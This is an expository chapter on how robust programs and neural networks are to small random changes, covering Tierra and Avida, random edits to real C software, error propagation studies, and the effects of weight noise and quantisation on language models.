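Random edits to programs had a bad reputation long before Dijkstra's talk. In 1966, mathematicians and biologists met at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia to debate the theory of evolution. In *Algorithms and the Neo-Darwinian Theory of Evolution*, the French mathematician Marcel Schutzenberger (1967) used computer programs to argue that random mutation and selection couldn't explain evolution.

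Schutzenberger compared an organism's genes to a book, in which mutations are "typographic" changes that omit, duplicate or swap letters and pages without regard to meaning. Typographic distance can differ greatly from distance in meaning. For example, replacing the Latin names of plants with their common names throughout a botany textbook would change more of the text than replacing a few words on each page with nonsense, but it would change the meaning less. There is also a distance between organisms themselves, by which two trees are closer than a bush and a bird. Selection can work only if the typographic distance between genes agrees to some extent with the distance between organisms, and he saw no reason why it should.

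His evidence was that they don't agree in programs. He said that after random typographic changes, the chance of even seeing what the modified program would compute was less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because "it just jams". He described no experiment behind this figure, and it can't be right for single changes. Six of the nine edits to the price program leave it running and printing a number, and even changing one digit can do that.

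The biologists replied that genes are different from programs. The geneticist Richard Lewontin pointed out that some single changes to an enzyme only shift the acidity at which it works best, and that a large share of single changes to a gene leave the protein meaningful. C. H. Waddington, who chaired the session, thought that genes come in meaningful blocks that absorb most errors, just as a paragraph remains understandable despite a misprint. Schutzenberger accepted the biological facts but wanted to know what general principle made them possible, and how anyone could write a program that tolerates changes in the same way.

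The geneticist Alex Fraser told Schutzenberger that computer models of simple genetic systems reached good solutions surprisingly fast. Schutzenberger conceded that this worked for models based on numerical parameters, because their designers had built the parameters to correspond to the outcome. He was in effect distinguishing changes to parameters from changes to instructions, and his question was only about instructions.

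### A language designed for mutation

Around 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time while random errors alter their code. Ray (1995) wrote in *The Genetic Language* that computer scientists generally assumed machine code could not evolve, because random changes would always produce programs that didn't work. Artificial-life researchers called this problem *brittleness*. Ray thought the assumption was probably true of existing machine languages, but only because nobody had designed them to withstand random changes.

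The word "brittle" covered two claims, that almost no possible programs work and that any random change to a working program will probably break it. Adami (1995) made both in *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems*. Angeles, Stephens and Waelbroeck (1997), in *Emergence of Algorithmic Languages in Genetic Systems*, began from the fact that only a small fraction of symbol sequences make sense to a given computer. But the first claim doesn't imply the second, because working programs could be extremely rare overall and still be similar enough that many small changes to one produce another. *Computational Brittleness and the Evolution of Computer Viruses* looked for similarities between the code of working programs and concluded that programs are "far less brittle than expected".

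Ray made four main changes to ordinary machine language:

- A meaningless or impossible instruction doesn't crash the machine. The processor ignores it and goes on to the next one.
- Every pattern of five bits is a valid instruction, which gives 32 instructions in all.
- Instructions contain no numbers. An ordinary machine instruction has 16 to 32 bits, so there are between tens of thousands and billions of possible patterns, mostly because numbers are part of the instruction. Ray wanted a vocabulary closer in size to the genetic code, which has 64 "words" for 20 amino acids.
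- Jumps go to a pattern instead of a numbered place. A short pattern of do-nothing instructions follows the jump, and the processor continues from the nearest place where the complementary pattern occurs, with 0 and 1 exchanged. If the pattern after the jump is 0110, the processor looks for 1001.

With addressing by pattern, the extra line that did nothing would not have broken the price program, because the target's pattern would have moved down with the target. The other changes mainly prevent crashes. In the version of the instruction set that Adami used, 10000 means "subtract 1" and 10001 means "add two numbers". Flipping the last bit turns one instruction into the other, and the resulting program always runs, but there is no reason to expect it to do anything useful.

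The programs did evolve, starting from a hand-written ancestor of about 80 instructions. Ray acknowledged that this proved little, because he had tested only one language and couldn't tell which of its features had helped. He later tested three more, which differed in how well they evolved, but he still didn't know why. He also had no data for his suspicion that a huge instruction set makes code brittle.

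### Controlled tests in Avida

In *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002) compared languages more systematically in Avida, a similar system. They began with a version of redcode, the language of an earlier experiment in which populations of self-copying programs had died out. Redcode instructions include *arguments*, which specify the data or addresses the instructions work on. More than 99.7% of mutations in code that ran were harmful, and nearly all the rest were neutral. After the first 70 generations, no mutation in any of 100 trials was an improvement.

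Ofria and colleagues agreed with Ray that arguments were the main cause. An instruction and its arguments have to suit each other, and changing them independently rarely produces a combination that makes sense. Unprotected shared memory made things worse, because one broken program could write over parts of hundreds of others before it died, and in time this wiped out the whole population. In Avida, each program has its own memory, which the others can't overwrite.

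They then ran 100 trials with each of five instruction sets, none of which used arguments. To measure a program's robustness, they tried every possible replacement of a single instruction and calculated

robustness = N / ((D − 1) × L),

where N is the number of replacements that do no harm, D is the number of instructions in the language and L is the length of the program. The standard set has 28 instructions, so a program of 100 instructions has 27 × 100 = 2,700 possible replacements. The hand-written ancestor had a robustness of only 0.005, which would mean that about 14 of the 2,700 do no harm. Ofria and colleagues blamed "clumsy human design", and evolution raised the figure in all five sets.

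These numbers reflect a stricter standard than passing software tests. In Avida, a mutation that slows copying counts as harmful, because faster competitors soon displace the program. A word processor that takes 1% longer to open would still pass most tests.

The trials also show how brittleness can develop without a human programmer. To copy itself, a program has to know its own length. The ancestor found its length by searching for a marker at its end, which still worked after an insertion or deletion. In most trials with the standard set, evolution replaced this method with a shortcut in which the program searched for the position of its copying loop, then did some arithmetic, typically doubling, that happened to turn that position into its length. Programs that used the shortcut needed fewer instructions and so copied themselves faster. But the shortcut was correct for only one length,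 so any later change in length required several other changes at the same time. Only 18% of the trials kept a flexible method.

One of the other sets included an instruction that returns the program's length. Programs evolved to use it in 96 of 100 trials, and could then grow or shrink much more easily. In the set without pattern addressing, the ancestor contained its own length as a fixed value, and programs rarely changed length and adapted poorly.

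### The price of robustness

Evolution can favour robust programs even when they copy themselves more slowly. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain this with two strains. One in ten mutations is harmless in strain A and one in five in strain B; the rest are fatal. If half of all offspring have a mutation, 55% of A's offspring survive (the unmutated half plus a tenth of the rest), compared with 60% of B's. The table also shows what happens if A copies itself 1.5 times as fast.

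| Offspring with a mutation | A's growth, equal speed | A's growth, 1.5 times as fast | B's growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 0.55 | 0.825 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The faster strain wins when half the offspring have mutations and loses when all of them do.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) describes an experiment that confirmed the prediction. It used 40 pairs of populations, each pair descended from a single ancestor. One population in each pair had four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, the researchers took the 12 pairs with the largest differences in copying speed and made the two strains in each pair compete. The strain that evolved at the low mutation rate copied itself at least 50% faster in every pair, and more than ten times faster in two of them. It won all 12 contests at low mutation rates and lost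 all 12 at high ones. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest", because the strains that won at high mutation rates had lower peak performance but lost less of it when they mutated.

It is less clear exactly what makes the robust programs robust. Wilke and Adami report that programs of fixed length also become more robust, so padding with unused instructions can't be the whole explanation. The programs seem to encode the same information in a more fault-tolerant way, sometimes redundantly, and to give up highly optimised functions. They usually become slower as a result.

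Michael Conrad, who studied computing in biological systems, argued in 1988 that there is a more general trade-off between programmability and adaptability. He called a system effectively programmable if its user's manual is finite. Such a manual is useful only if each instruction does exactly what the manual specifies, and this precision means the rest of the system can do little to compensate when an instruction is wrong. Conrad thought redundancy could help evolution by opening "extradimensional bypasses" to higher fitness peaks.

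For example, a bypass could get a program past the point of stagnation where the two instructions that save and fetch a number both use place X, although Y would be better. First, a mutation adds a second instruction that saves the number in Y as well. The program still works, only slightly more slowly. The fetching instruction can then switch to Y, and after that the original saving instruction can disappear. Each of the three steps is a single edit, and the program works after every one. The route depends on an instruction that does nothing useful at first, which a programmer who wanted short, fast code would have deleted.

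## How often does a random change leave working software unharmed?

Tierra and Avida used experimental languages, and their programs did little except copy themselves. Schulte and colleagues tried random edits on ordinary software, including the compression program bzip2, the text-search tool grep and the web server lighttpd. More than a third of the edits caused no test failures.

### A third of the edits

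Mutational robustness is the share of random edits to a program that are neutral. An edit that stops the program from compiling counts as harmful. The share depends on both the kinds of edit and the tests.

Schulte and colleagues used 22 programs that together had more than 150,000 lines of C and 23,151 tests. Fourteen were everyday software, four came from a Siemens collection that researchers use to study testing, and four were textbook sorting programs. For each program, they made at least 200 different variants by copying code, 200 by deleting it and 200 by swapping it, and they did this in both C and assembly code.

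To avoid inflating the results, they edited only code that at least one test runs, since an edit anywhere else would always pass. They also counted variants as one if they compiled to the same machine code.

On average, 36.8% of the variants passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. Pass rates did not differ systematically between the C and assembly versions. Although most random edits (63.2%) broke the program, far more left it working than Schutzenberger's claim that a randomly edited program "just jams" would suggest.

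The C figures need some caution because seven of the 14 everyday programs score exactly 33.3%. Each figure comes from at least 600 variants, so seven identical results are hard to explain by chance. The assembly figures for the same seven programs range from 28.0% to 90.4%.

### Are the tests too weak to notice?

The 90.4% figure comes from tiff, an image library whose ten tests run only 15.4% of its statements. Many of the edits counted as harmless may well be faults that the tests missed.

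Engineers who use *mutation testing*, which judges a set of tests by how many random edits it catches, normally treat surviving variants as evidence of weak tests. *Software Entropy* says that if many of a program's neighbours pass, the tests are too permissive. According to *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025), the literature usually takes a catch rate above 80% as a sign of good tests. The tests in the main study caught 63.2%, although mutation testing normally uses different kinds of edit from that study's. The objection also predicts what *Latent Mutants* (2025) calls latent variants, which pass today's tests but fail those of a later version.

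Schulte and colleagues expected this objection and compared programs with tests of different quality:

| Programs | Tests for each program | Statements the tests run | Variants that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 sorting programs | 10 | 100% | 26.7% |
| 4 Siemens programs | 1,608 to 13,494 | 82% to 96% | 29.8% |
| 14 everyday programs | 5 to 360 | 38% on average | 43.7% |

Weak tests probably explain part of the result for everyday software, since its figure is 17 percentage points higher than the figure for sorting programs. But the two groups also differ in size and purpose, so weak tests may not explain the whole gap. Even when the tests ran every instruction, about a quarter of the edits passed.

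However, a test can run an instruction without checking what it did. Schulte and colleagues gave bubble sort, a simple sorting program, a test that ignored the output and required only that the program compile and run without crashing. Under this test, 84.8% of variants passed, compared with about 26% under the proper tests. Roughly seven in ten of the variants that ran without crashing therefore failed to sort correctly.

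In tests of every simple change to the lines that actually run in a range of C, C++ and CUDA programs (CUDA is Nvidia's language for graphics processors), up to 89% of the changed programs that compiled ran without error. But a program can run without error and still be useless, so this figure doesn't show how many still worked correctly. After one edit to its comparison, the price program from the previous section ran without error but printed 1 instead of 55. Apple's duplicated "goto fail" caused no crash either.

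The choice of programming language also affects how often a random change is harmless. Schulte and colleagues tested four sorting methods in C, C++, Haskell and OCaml, with tests that covered every instruction. On average, 27.9% of changes were harmless, but the rate ranged from 11.4% for quicksort in OCaml to 46.0% for merge sort in C++.

### What the surviving variants did

As a further check, they examined 35 neutral variants of bubble sort by hand:

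| What the edit did | Variants |
| --- | --- |
| Printed different whitespace between the numbers | 12 |
| Changed internal values that didn't matter | 10 |
| Added extra or redundant computation | 6 |
| Added or altered a redundant condition | 3 |
| Left out an explicit return value | 2 |
| Changed code that can never run | 1 |
| Removed an optimisation | 1 |

All 35 still met the specification, which was to print the numbers in sorted order with whitespace between them. This is good evidence that the tests were not simply missing faults, though it comes from one very simple program whose specification allows any whitespace. Another program that expected a particular layout might be unable to read the output of the 12 variants in the first row.

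The review also shows why it is useful to separate neutral variants from *equivalent* ones. An equivalent variant behaves exactly like the original on every possible input, so no test can tell them apart. All equivalent variants are neutral, but a neutral variant may behave differently on inputs that the tests don't include. For example, this program finds the position of the highest price in a list:

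```
1  set best to 1
2  for each i from 2 to the end of the list:
3      if price i > price best, set best to i
4  print best
```

Suppose there are two tests, the lists (3, 5, 9) and (9, 5, 3), for which the program should print 3 and 1.

| Edit | Passes both tests? | What it does on other lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "from 2" becomes "from 1" | yes | always agrees with the original, because it only adds a comparison of the first price with itself |
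| ">" becomes "≥" | yes | prints 3 instead of 2 for (3, 7, 7), where both positions hold the highest price |
| "from 2" becomes "from 3" | yes | prints 3 instead of 2 for (3, 9, 5), which is wrong |
| ">" becomes "<" | no | finds the lowest price |

Starting from 1 gives an equivalent variant. Using "≥" gives a neutral variant that isn't equivalent but is still correct if the task is only to find a position with the highest price. Starting from 3 gives a faulty program that happens to pass both tests.

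The "≥" variant is neither equivalent to the original nor a sign of a missing test, though mutation testing usually assumes that any variant that passes the tests must be one or the other. A test that required position 2 for (3, 7, 7) would reject this variant even though it is correct. Schulte and colleagues argue that tests written to catch every non-equivalent variant can require more than the specification does.

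They count at least 29 of the 35 bubble-sort variants as valid but not equivalent, including some that differ only in running time or internal values. Fourteen of the 35 differ from the original in output, 12 in whitespace and two in the value they return. If the 35 are typical and any difference in output counts as damage, the robustness of bubble sort's C code would fall from 27.3% to about 16%.

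Equivalent variants are hard to count because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites a range of 4% to 39% of all variants. Schulte and colleagues found rates between 6% and 10% in four earlier papers that all used the same kinds of edit as one another. The rates in those four papers are well below the 36.8% rate for neutral variants, as one would expect if many neutral variants aren't equivalent, but the papers used different kinds of edit from Schulte and colleagues.

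### 250 edits away from the original

A program that passes its tests after one edit may fail them after many. To test this, Schulte and colleagues made 100 neutral variants of an insertion-sort program with 175 lines of assembly code. They edited these variants at random and kept those that still passed the tests until they had a new set of 100. After 250 rounds, every program in the set was 250 neutral edits away from the original and still passed.

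The programs became more robust as the edits accumulated, partly because they grew longer and collected useless instructions. But robustness also rose slightly when the researchers allowed no program to exceed the original length. A variant that can tolerate more of the possible edits is more likely to survive the next one, so the procedure favours robust programs even though nobody selects for robustness directly. Populations of fixed-length programs in Avida also became more robust.

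The experiment depended on testing after every edit. If each random edit independently had a 36.8% chance of doing no harm, about 5% of programs would be unharmed after three untested edits, 0.7% after five, and about one in 20,000 after ten. Real edits aren't fully independent, since a later one may hit code that an earlier one made useless, but untested edits still ruin a program quickly.

The programs on this flat ground all work, unlike those in Minsky's mesa phenomenon, where the search moved among programs that all failed. Small steps still don't show which direction leads to a better program, but they can add up to a large change without the program ever breaking. Conrad's "extradimensional bypasses" rely on such steps.

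### Accidental repairs

Some neutral variants were better than the original program. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and set aside a test for each bug. For each program, they then made 5,000 variants that passed its existing tests, and checked whether any also passed the tests for the bugs. In eight of the 11 programs, at least one variant did.

Only 12 of the 55 bugs had a repair, though, and only 207 of the 55,000 variants (about one in 270) repaired a bug. Most repairs left the bug in place and changed another part of the program so that the bug no longer showed. Only 3% changed the line that contained the bug. A variant counted as a repair if it passed one extra test, so it may still fail on other inputs the bug affects.

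The experiment could detect improvements but not new faults. The original program failed all the tests the researchers had set aside, so a variant could only match it or do better on them. Some of the 55,000 variants may contain new errors that no test caught. The results show that neutral variants can differ from the original in ways that matter to users, but not how often the difference is for the worse.

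### How an error disappears

Many neutral edits affect nothing that the output depends on. Others produce a wrong value while the program runs, but a later operation removes the error before it reaches the output. Petke, Clark and Langdon (2021), in *Software Robustness*, call this *failed disruption propagation* and point out that researchers in testing, security and reliability had studied it separately under different names.

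They attribute this to information loss. Suppose a program converts pence to whole pounds by dividing by 100 and dropping the remainder. Both 1,234 and 1,235 become 12, so a one-penny error disappears. Adding a penny changes the result only if the last two digits are 99, which is one case in 100. If the program added 7 instead of dividing, every error would survive, because subtracting 7 would always recover the original number.

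Petke and colleagues propose that an error can disappear only if later code loses information, and that the error is more likely to disappear when the code loses more. Most operations lose some information. A comparison reduces two numbers to a yes or no, and multiplying by zero discards the other number. Addition combines two 32-bit numbers into one. Langdon's example is that 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so you can't tell from the 8 which numbers were added.

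But losing information isn't enough to hide an error. If only one of the two numbers is wrong, the sum is wrong too. For example, if 3 + 5 becomes 4 + 5, the sum changes from 8 to 9. Exact addition hides errors only when both numbers are wrong and the errors cancel.

### Nearly ten million injected errors

Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how far errors travel through programs. He used genetic programming, which creates new programs by recombining the more successful ones, to produce expressions that calculate the first 20 Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8..., each the sum of the previous two). An expression consists of nested operations, such as (a + b) × c, and the outermost operation gives the output. The depth of an expression is the number of levels of nesting.

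Langdon chose ten expressions that had evolved for 1,000 generations. Together they had 487,186 points at which an operation or an input supplies a value. He replaced the value at each point in turn with a random 32-bit number and recalculated the output for all 20 positions in the sequence. Of the 9,743,720 errors he injected this way, 99.7% didn't change the output.

Whether an error persisted depended mainly on depth. The share of errors still present fell exponentially, to between e^(−d/3) and e^(−d/5) after d levels. After ten levels, between 4% and 14% remained, and removing 99% took 14 to 23 levels. The size of the error hardly mattered, since adding 1 gave almost the same results as substituting a random number.

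Langdon also looked at where the errors caused by adding 1 disappeared. Among errors that disappeared at the same point for all 20 positions, a fifth disappeared at a multiplication by zero. The rest disappeared at a function that looks up earlier answers and returns a default value if the requested position is invalid.

Langdon concludes that software in general "is not fragile", but the 99.7% is poor evidence for this. Expressions in genetic programming tend to fill up with useless code, and he set no limit on their size. In the smallest expression, adding 1 could affect the output at about 58 of the 771 points. In one with 53,305 points, it could do so at only about 17. The percentage is high mostly because the expressions contain so much code far from the output, which a programmer would not have written. Only five of the ten expressions calculated all 20 numbers correctly before he changed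 them.

In an earlier experiment that did not use evolution, Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021, *Dissipative Polynomials*) generated ten random expressions, each with 12,500 additions and multiplications. They replaced one randomly chosen part of each expression with different code, an instruction-level change, and compared the outputs on 1,001 inputs. In nine of the ten expressions, no output changed.

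The tenth change was only 47 levels from the output, while the others were at least 142 levels away. It altered 26 of the 1,001 outputs, and the average difference was about 0.00000005. In these programs, additions can hide errors because the computer rounds the results. In one case, the researchers replaced a single x with an expression of 67 parts. The average difference was about 1 at first, fell to about 0.0001 after a multiplication two levels further up, and disappeared after 113 levels.

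So errors can disappear without evolution. But all the inputs and constants lay between −1 and 1, and multiplying by a number in that range shrinks an error. An ordinary program also rarely passes a value through hundreds of arithmetic operations without using it for anything else.

### Correctness attraction in small programs

In *Correctness Attraction*, Danglot, Preux and colleagues (2016) tested more typical code. Their ten Java programs ranged from 42 to 568 lines and included programs for sorting, encryption and finding edges in pictures. For each program, they could check whether the whole output was correct. For example, they decompressed a compressed text and compared it with the original.

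Researchers ran a set of programs repeatedly and changed one value once during each run, either adding 1 to a whole number or reversing a true-or-false value. They used a separate run for each time a program reached each suitable place in its code, for a total of 2,917,701 runs. The output was completely correct in 67.76% of them. The researchers call this *correctness attraction*, by analogy with a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push.

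| Program | Correct after adding 1 to a number | Correct after reversing a true-or-false value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge detection | 94% | 72% |
| Roots of polynomials | 90% | 84% |
| Quicksort | 77% | 47% |
| Compression | 76% | 0.8% |
| Linear regression | 47% | 0.04% |
| MD5 | 29% | 1% |
| Average of all ten programs | 66% | 37% |

True-or-false values usually determine which instructions run next, so it makes sense that reversing them does more damage. Similarly, changing a comparison in a program can do more damage than changing a number.

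Danglot and colleagues then examined the most tolerant places by hand. Quicksort picks one item and divides the others into smaller and larger ones. Any item works, so changing the choice never affected the result. The polynomial program improves an estimate step by step until it is close enough, and a disturbance usually only adds a few steps. The edge detector averages neighbouring pixels, which removes a slight change in one pixel's brightness.

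Some of this tolerance works in only one direction. The Sudoku solver was always right when the researchers made it set aside memory for one row or column too many, but never when they made it set aside one too few. In other cases, the tolerance depended on the test inputs. The MD5 program could skip certain passes of a loop when the texts were only 100 characters long, but skipping them broke the output when the texts had 10,000 characters. Danglot and colleagues therefore warn that their figures may be too high.

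MD5 also doesn't fit well with the idea that greater information loss hides more errors. It reduces a text of any length to 128 bits, so it can discard a great deal, yet most disturbances changed its result. Its designers intended this, so that people could tell whether someone had altered a text. Whether an error stays hidden seems to depend more on how an operation loses information than on how much it loses.

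These results can't simply be combined with those for edited programs, because each disturbance affected one moment in one run, while an edit takes effect every time the program reaches the edited instruction. Some expressions in quicksort ran more than 9,000 times over the 20 test arrays, and the experiment changed only one of those evaluations per run. The 67.76% figure is consistent with Dijkstra's claim that the smallest changes *can* have drastic effects. In quicksort, adding 1 broke the output every time at three of the 41 places and never at 19 others.

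### Faults that programmers really made

Random disturbances may not resemble human mistakes. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) measured how often 386 real faults from six Java projects corrupted a program's internal state without affecting anything a test could observe. This almost never happened when tests examined small units of code separately, but it was substantially more common when they examined the whole program.

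The difference between the two levels is what one would expect if errors disappear with distance, since a test of a small unit checks the result soon after the fault. But errors were almost never hidden within units, which counts against the idea that ordinary code absorbs most mistakes almost immediately. The collection may understate how often errors disappear, because it contains only faults that somebody noticed and fixed, and a fault that never affects the output is unlikely to be noticed.

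## Why does a small change to a network's weights usually have a small effect?

A network's outputs vary continuously with its weights, so a small enough change to the weights always has a small effect on the outputs, as in Bremermann's equations. This protection is more basic than the one in programs, where many errors disappear because a later operation discards information.

Continuity doesn't determine how small a change must be to have a small effect. A network could be continuous and still so sensitive that moving one weight by a millionth ruined it. The network's slopes and curvatures determine how large a change it can tolerate.

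### A network with four weights

A tiny network shows how a change travels. It has two units, each of which multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The output is a weighted sum of the two results. Take an input of 2, first-layer weights of 1.0 and 0.5, and second-layer weights of 0.8 and −0.4:

- first unit: 1.0 × 2 = 2
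- second unit: 0.5 × 2 = 1
- output: 0.8 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.2

Raising the first weight by 1%, to 1.01, raises the first unit's result to 2.02 and the output to 1.216. The output rises by 0.016, which is the change in the weight (0.01) times the input (2) times the next weight (0.8). The product of the last two factors, 1.6, is the *derivative* of the output with respect to this weight, or how much the output changes per unit change in the weight. For the other three weights, the derivatives are −0.8, 2 and 1.

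When several weights change by small amounts δ₁, δ₂ and so on, their effects nearly add up:

change in output ≈ δ₁ × (derivative for weight 1) + δ₂ × (derivative for weight 2) + …

If all four weights grow by 1%, this formula predicts a rise of 0.024, and the true rise is 0.02412. The same formula works for a network with billions of weights, because such a network also consists of sums, products and continuous functions. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at 0, but its value doesn't jump.

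### How much damage does random noise do?

Training reduces the loss, so the effect on the loss matters more than the effect on one output. For a small change δ to the weights w, the loss L is approximately

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss for weight i. Hᵢⱼ measures how much that slope changes as weight j moves, and the table of all the Hᵢⱼ values is the *Hessian*. Its diagonal entries, Hᵢᵢ, are the curvatures for single weights.

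Now suppose each δᵢ is a separate random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Averaging over many draws simplifies the formula:

1. The slope terms average to zero, because each δᵢ is negative as often as it is positive.
2. The terms with two different weights average to zero for the same reason.
3. In the terms with i = j, the average of δᵢ² is σ².

The average rise in the loss is therefore about ½σ² × (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + …). The sum in brackets is the *trace* of the Hessian.

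Suppose the small network's correct output for an input of 2 is 1.2 and the loss is the squared error. Each curvature is then twice the square of the corresponding derivative, so the trace is 2 × (1.6² + 0.8² + 2² + 1²) = 16.4. Noise of size 0.01 should raise the loss by 0.00082 on average, and noise of size 0.1 by 0.082. The exact averages are 0.00082 and 0.083. Making the noise ten times smaller therefore makes the average rise in loss about a hundred times smaller, which is the main reason small random changes to a trained network have such mild effects.

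The formula applies only to random changes. The effect of a random change of a given length depends, on average, on the average curvature, here 16.4 ÷ 4 = 4.1. A change of the same length in the direction of greatest curvature depends on the largest curvature, 16.4. With billions of weights, the gap between the effects of a random change and one chosen by an attacker can be far wider.

### Does the formula hold for language models?

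Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested a similar prediction by adding noise to the weights of open language models and measuring the *KL divergence*, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to each possible next word. KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and can't be negative, so its slope is zero at the original weights, even if training stopped before reaching a minimum of the loss. In 126 cases with small noise, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 0.986, and no case was more than 11% off. At very large noise, the measured divergence was about 1.4 times the prediction.

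*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives losses for a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights. The loss is the average of −log(probability) for the words that actually came next. The last column shows the rise in loss at σ = 0.010, scaled in proportion to σ².

| Noise size σ | Loss | Measured rise | Rise by the σ² rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
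| 0 | 3.05 | | |
| 0.005 | 3.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.010 | 3.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.015 | 3.29 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 3.68 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 4.62 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.035 | 7.41 | 4.36 | 0.98 |

A loss of 3.05 corresponds to a *perplexity* of about 21, which means the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among 21 equally likely words. Noise of 0.010 raises the perplexity to 23, and noise of 0.035 raises it to about 1,650. The rule holds for noise up to about 0.010 and badly underestimates the damage beyond that. Within that range, the trace comes to about 1,600, or an average curvature of only 0.000013 per weight.

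Test scores change more abruptly. Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. Its coding score fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 at a noise size of 0.002, but it was 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. They call the region where the score stays nearly flat a "basin". Each answer counts as either right or wrong, so the score can stay level while the model's output probabilities shift.

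The paper also claims that at a noise size of 0.01, more than 90% of random directions leave the model's safety score unchanged. This is hard to believe, because the model can no longer write working code at 0.006, and elsewhere the paper uses 0.003 as the limit for safety.

Training can make a network more tolerant of changes to its weights. Chen and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-2 with noise of size 0.01 added to its weights throughout. Its loss without noise was slightly worse, at 3.11, but noise of 0.035 raised it only to 3.52. The robust strains in Avida showed a similar tradeoff between performance and tolerance.

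The effect of longer training is less clear. Chen and colleagues found that the basin widened during training. But in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that the same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had trained. Both findings could be right, because the experiments hardly overlap in the amount of training per weight. Chen and colleagues trained on roughly 160 words or word pieces per weight, while Springer and colleagues' main model, with 30 million weights, ranged from about 130 to more than 4,000. Sensitivity may fall at first and rise later, but neither experiment tested this.

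### Why a guarantee is so much weaker

An engineer might prefer a guarantee that covers every possible change of a given size. For a ReLU network without added constants, one can build such a guarantee layer by layer:

1. Let sₖ be the largest factor by which layer k can lengthen any list of numbers it receives.
2. Suppose the change to layer k can lengthen a list by at most ε × sₖ, where ε is a small fraction such as 1%.
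3. An error that arrives at layer k grows by a factor of at most sₖ, and the change to the layer adds some new error. ReLU never makes an error larger.
4. Adding this up over L layers, the output changes by at most (length of the input) × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L × ((1 + ε)^L − 1).

For the small network, s₁ is √(1² + 0.5²) and s₂ is √(0.8² + 0.4²), so their product is exactly 1. With ε = 1%, the output can change by at most 2 × 0.0201, or 0.040. Raising all the weights by 1% changed it by 0.024, so the bound is reasonably tight here.

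The worst-case bound becomes useless in deep networks because the layers' factors multiply. If each of 50 layers can double the length of its input, and each layer's weights change by 1%, the bound allows the output to change by about 700 trillion times the length of the network's input. The change could only get near that size if the signal pointed in the most stretched direction at every layer. If the layers keep typical signals at about the same length, and each adds a random error of 1%, the total error grows like the square root of the number of layers and reaches about 7% of the output after 50 layers.

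Other worst-case guarantees have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues derive one that doesn't multiply across layers, but for Qwen2.5-7B it covers only weight changes of length up to 0.01. Fine-tuning the model on a common instruction dataset changed its weights by 3.14, and the weights of the developers' long-text version are a distance of 152 from the original model's.

It works better to measure each layer's sensitivity than to bound it. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, show that for small errors

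rise in perplexity ≈ α₁t₁² + α₂t₂² + … + α_Lt_L²,

where tₗ is the size of the change to layer l relative to the size of its weights, and αₗ is a constant for that layer. They find each αₗ by adding noise to one layer at a time. This is the second-order expansion again, grouped by layer. It needs the model to be at a minimum, or the errors to average out to zero, since otherwise the slope terms would also count. As *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out, the theorem also covers only errors in the weights, and not errors in the numbers that pass between layers.

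### Storing weights with fewer bits

*Quantisation* means storing weights with fewer bits to save memory. Language models commonly use 16 bits per weight. With 4 bits there are only 16 possible codes, so nearly every weight has to move. Malinovskii and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. One of their rounding methods gave these results (MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%):

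| Bits per weight | Perplexity | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 5.61 | 65.4% |
| 4.26 | 5.91 | 63.5% |
| 4.02 | 6.02 | 63.3% |
| 3.25 | 7.11 | 57.6% |

Removing about three-quarters of the model's stored bits lowered its test score by only two points. Taking away one bit roughly doubles the rounding errors, which should make the rise in perplexity about four times as large. Going from 4.26 to 3.25 bits made the rise five times as large, from 0.30 to 1.50. The linear formula fails below about 3 bits.

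The rounding method also matters. At 3.25 bits, other methods produced perplexities from 6.39 to 8.06 for the same model, though all used the same amount of memory.

Felicio more recently tested 19 models with 1 to 72 billion weights. With simple rounding to the nearest permitted value, the median KL divergence was 0.0009 at 8 bits, 0.108 at 4 bits and 0.340 at 3 bits. At 2 bits it was between 8 and 18, and the most likely next word changed in at least 94% of places.

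### One term among many

Large networks are also protected by redundancy, which the four-weight example mostly lacks. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 products of equal size with random signs. The sum is typically about 32 times as large as one product, because 32 is roughly the square root of 1,000. Changing one weight by 1% then changes the sum by about 0.03%, and deleting the weight changes it by about 3%. Each term contributes to the sum regardless of the other terms, unlike the lines of the price program.

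Redundancy helps much less when every weight changes at once. If a thousand products have similar sizes and random signs, independent errors of 1% in each add up to about a third of one product, which is still about 1% of the sum. The relative error shrinks only if most of the products have the same sign, because the sum then grows faster than the total error. Redundancy also gives little protection if a few products are much larger than the rest.

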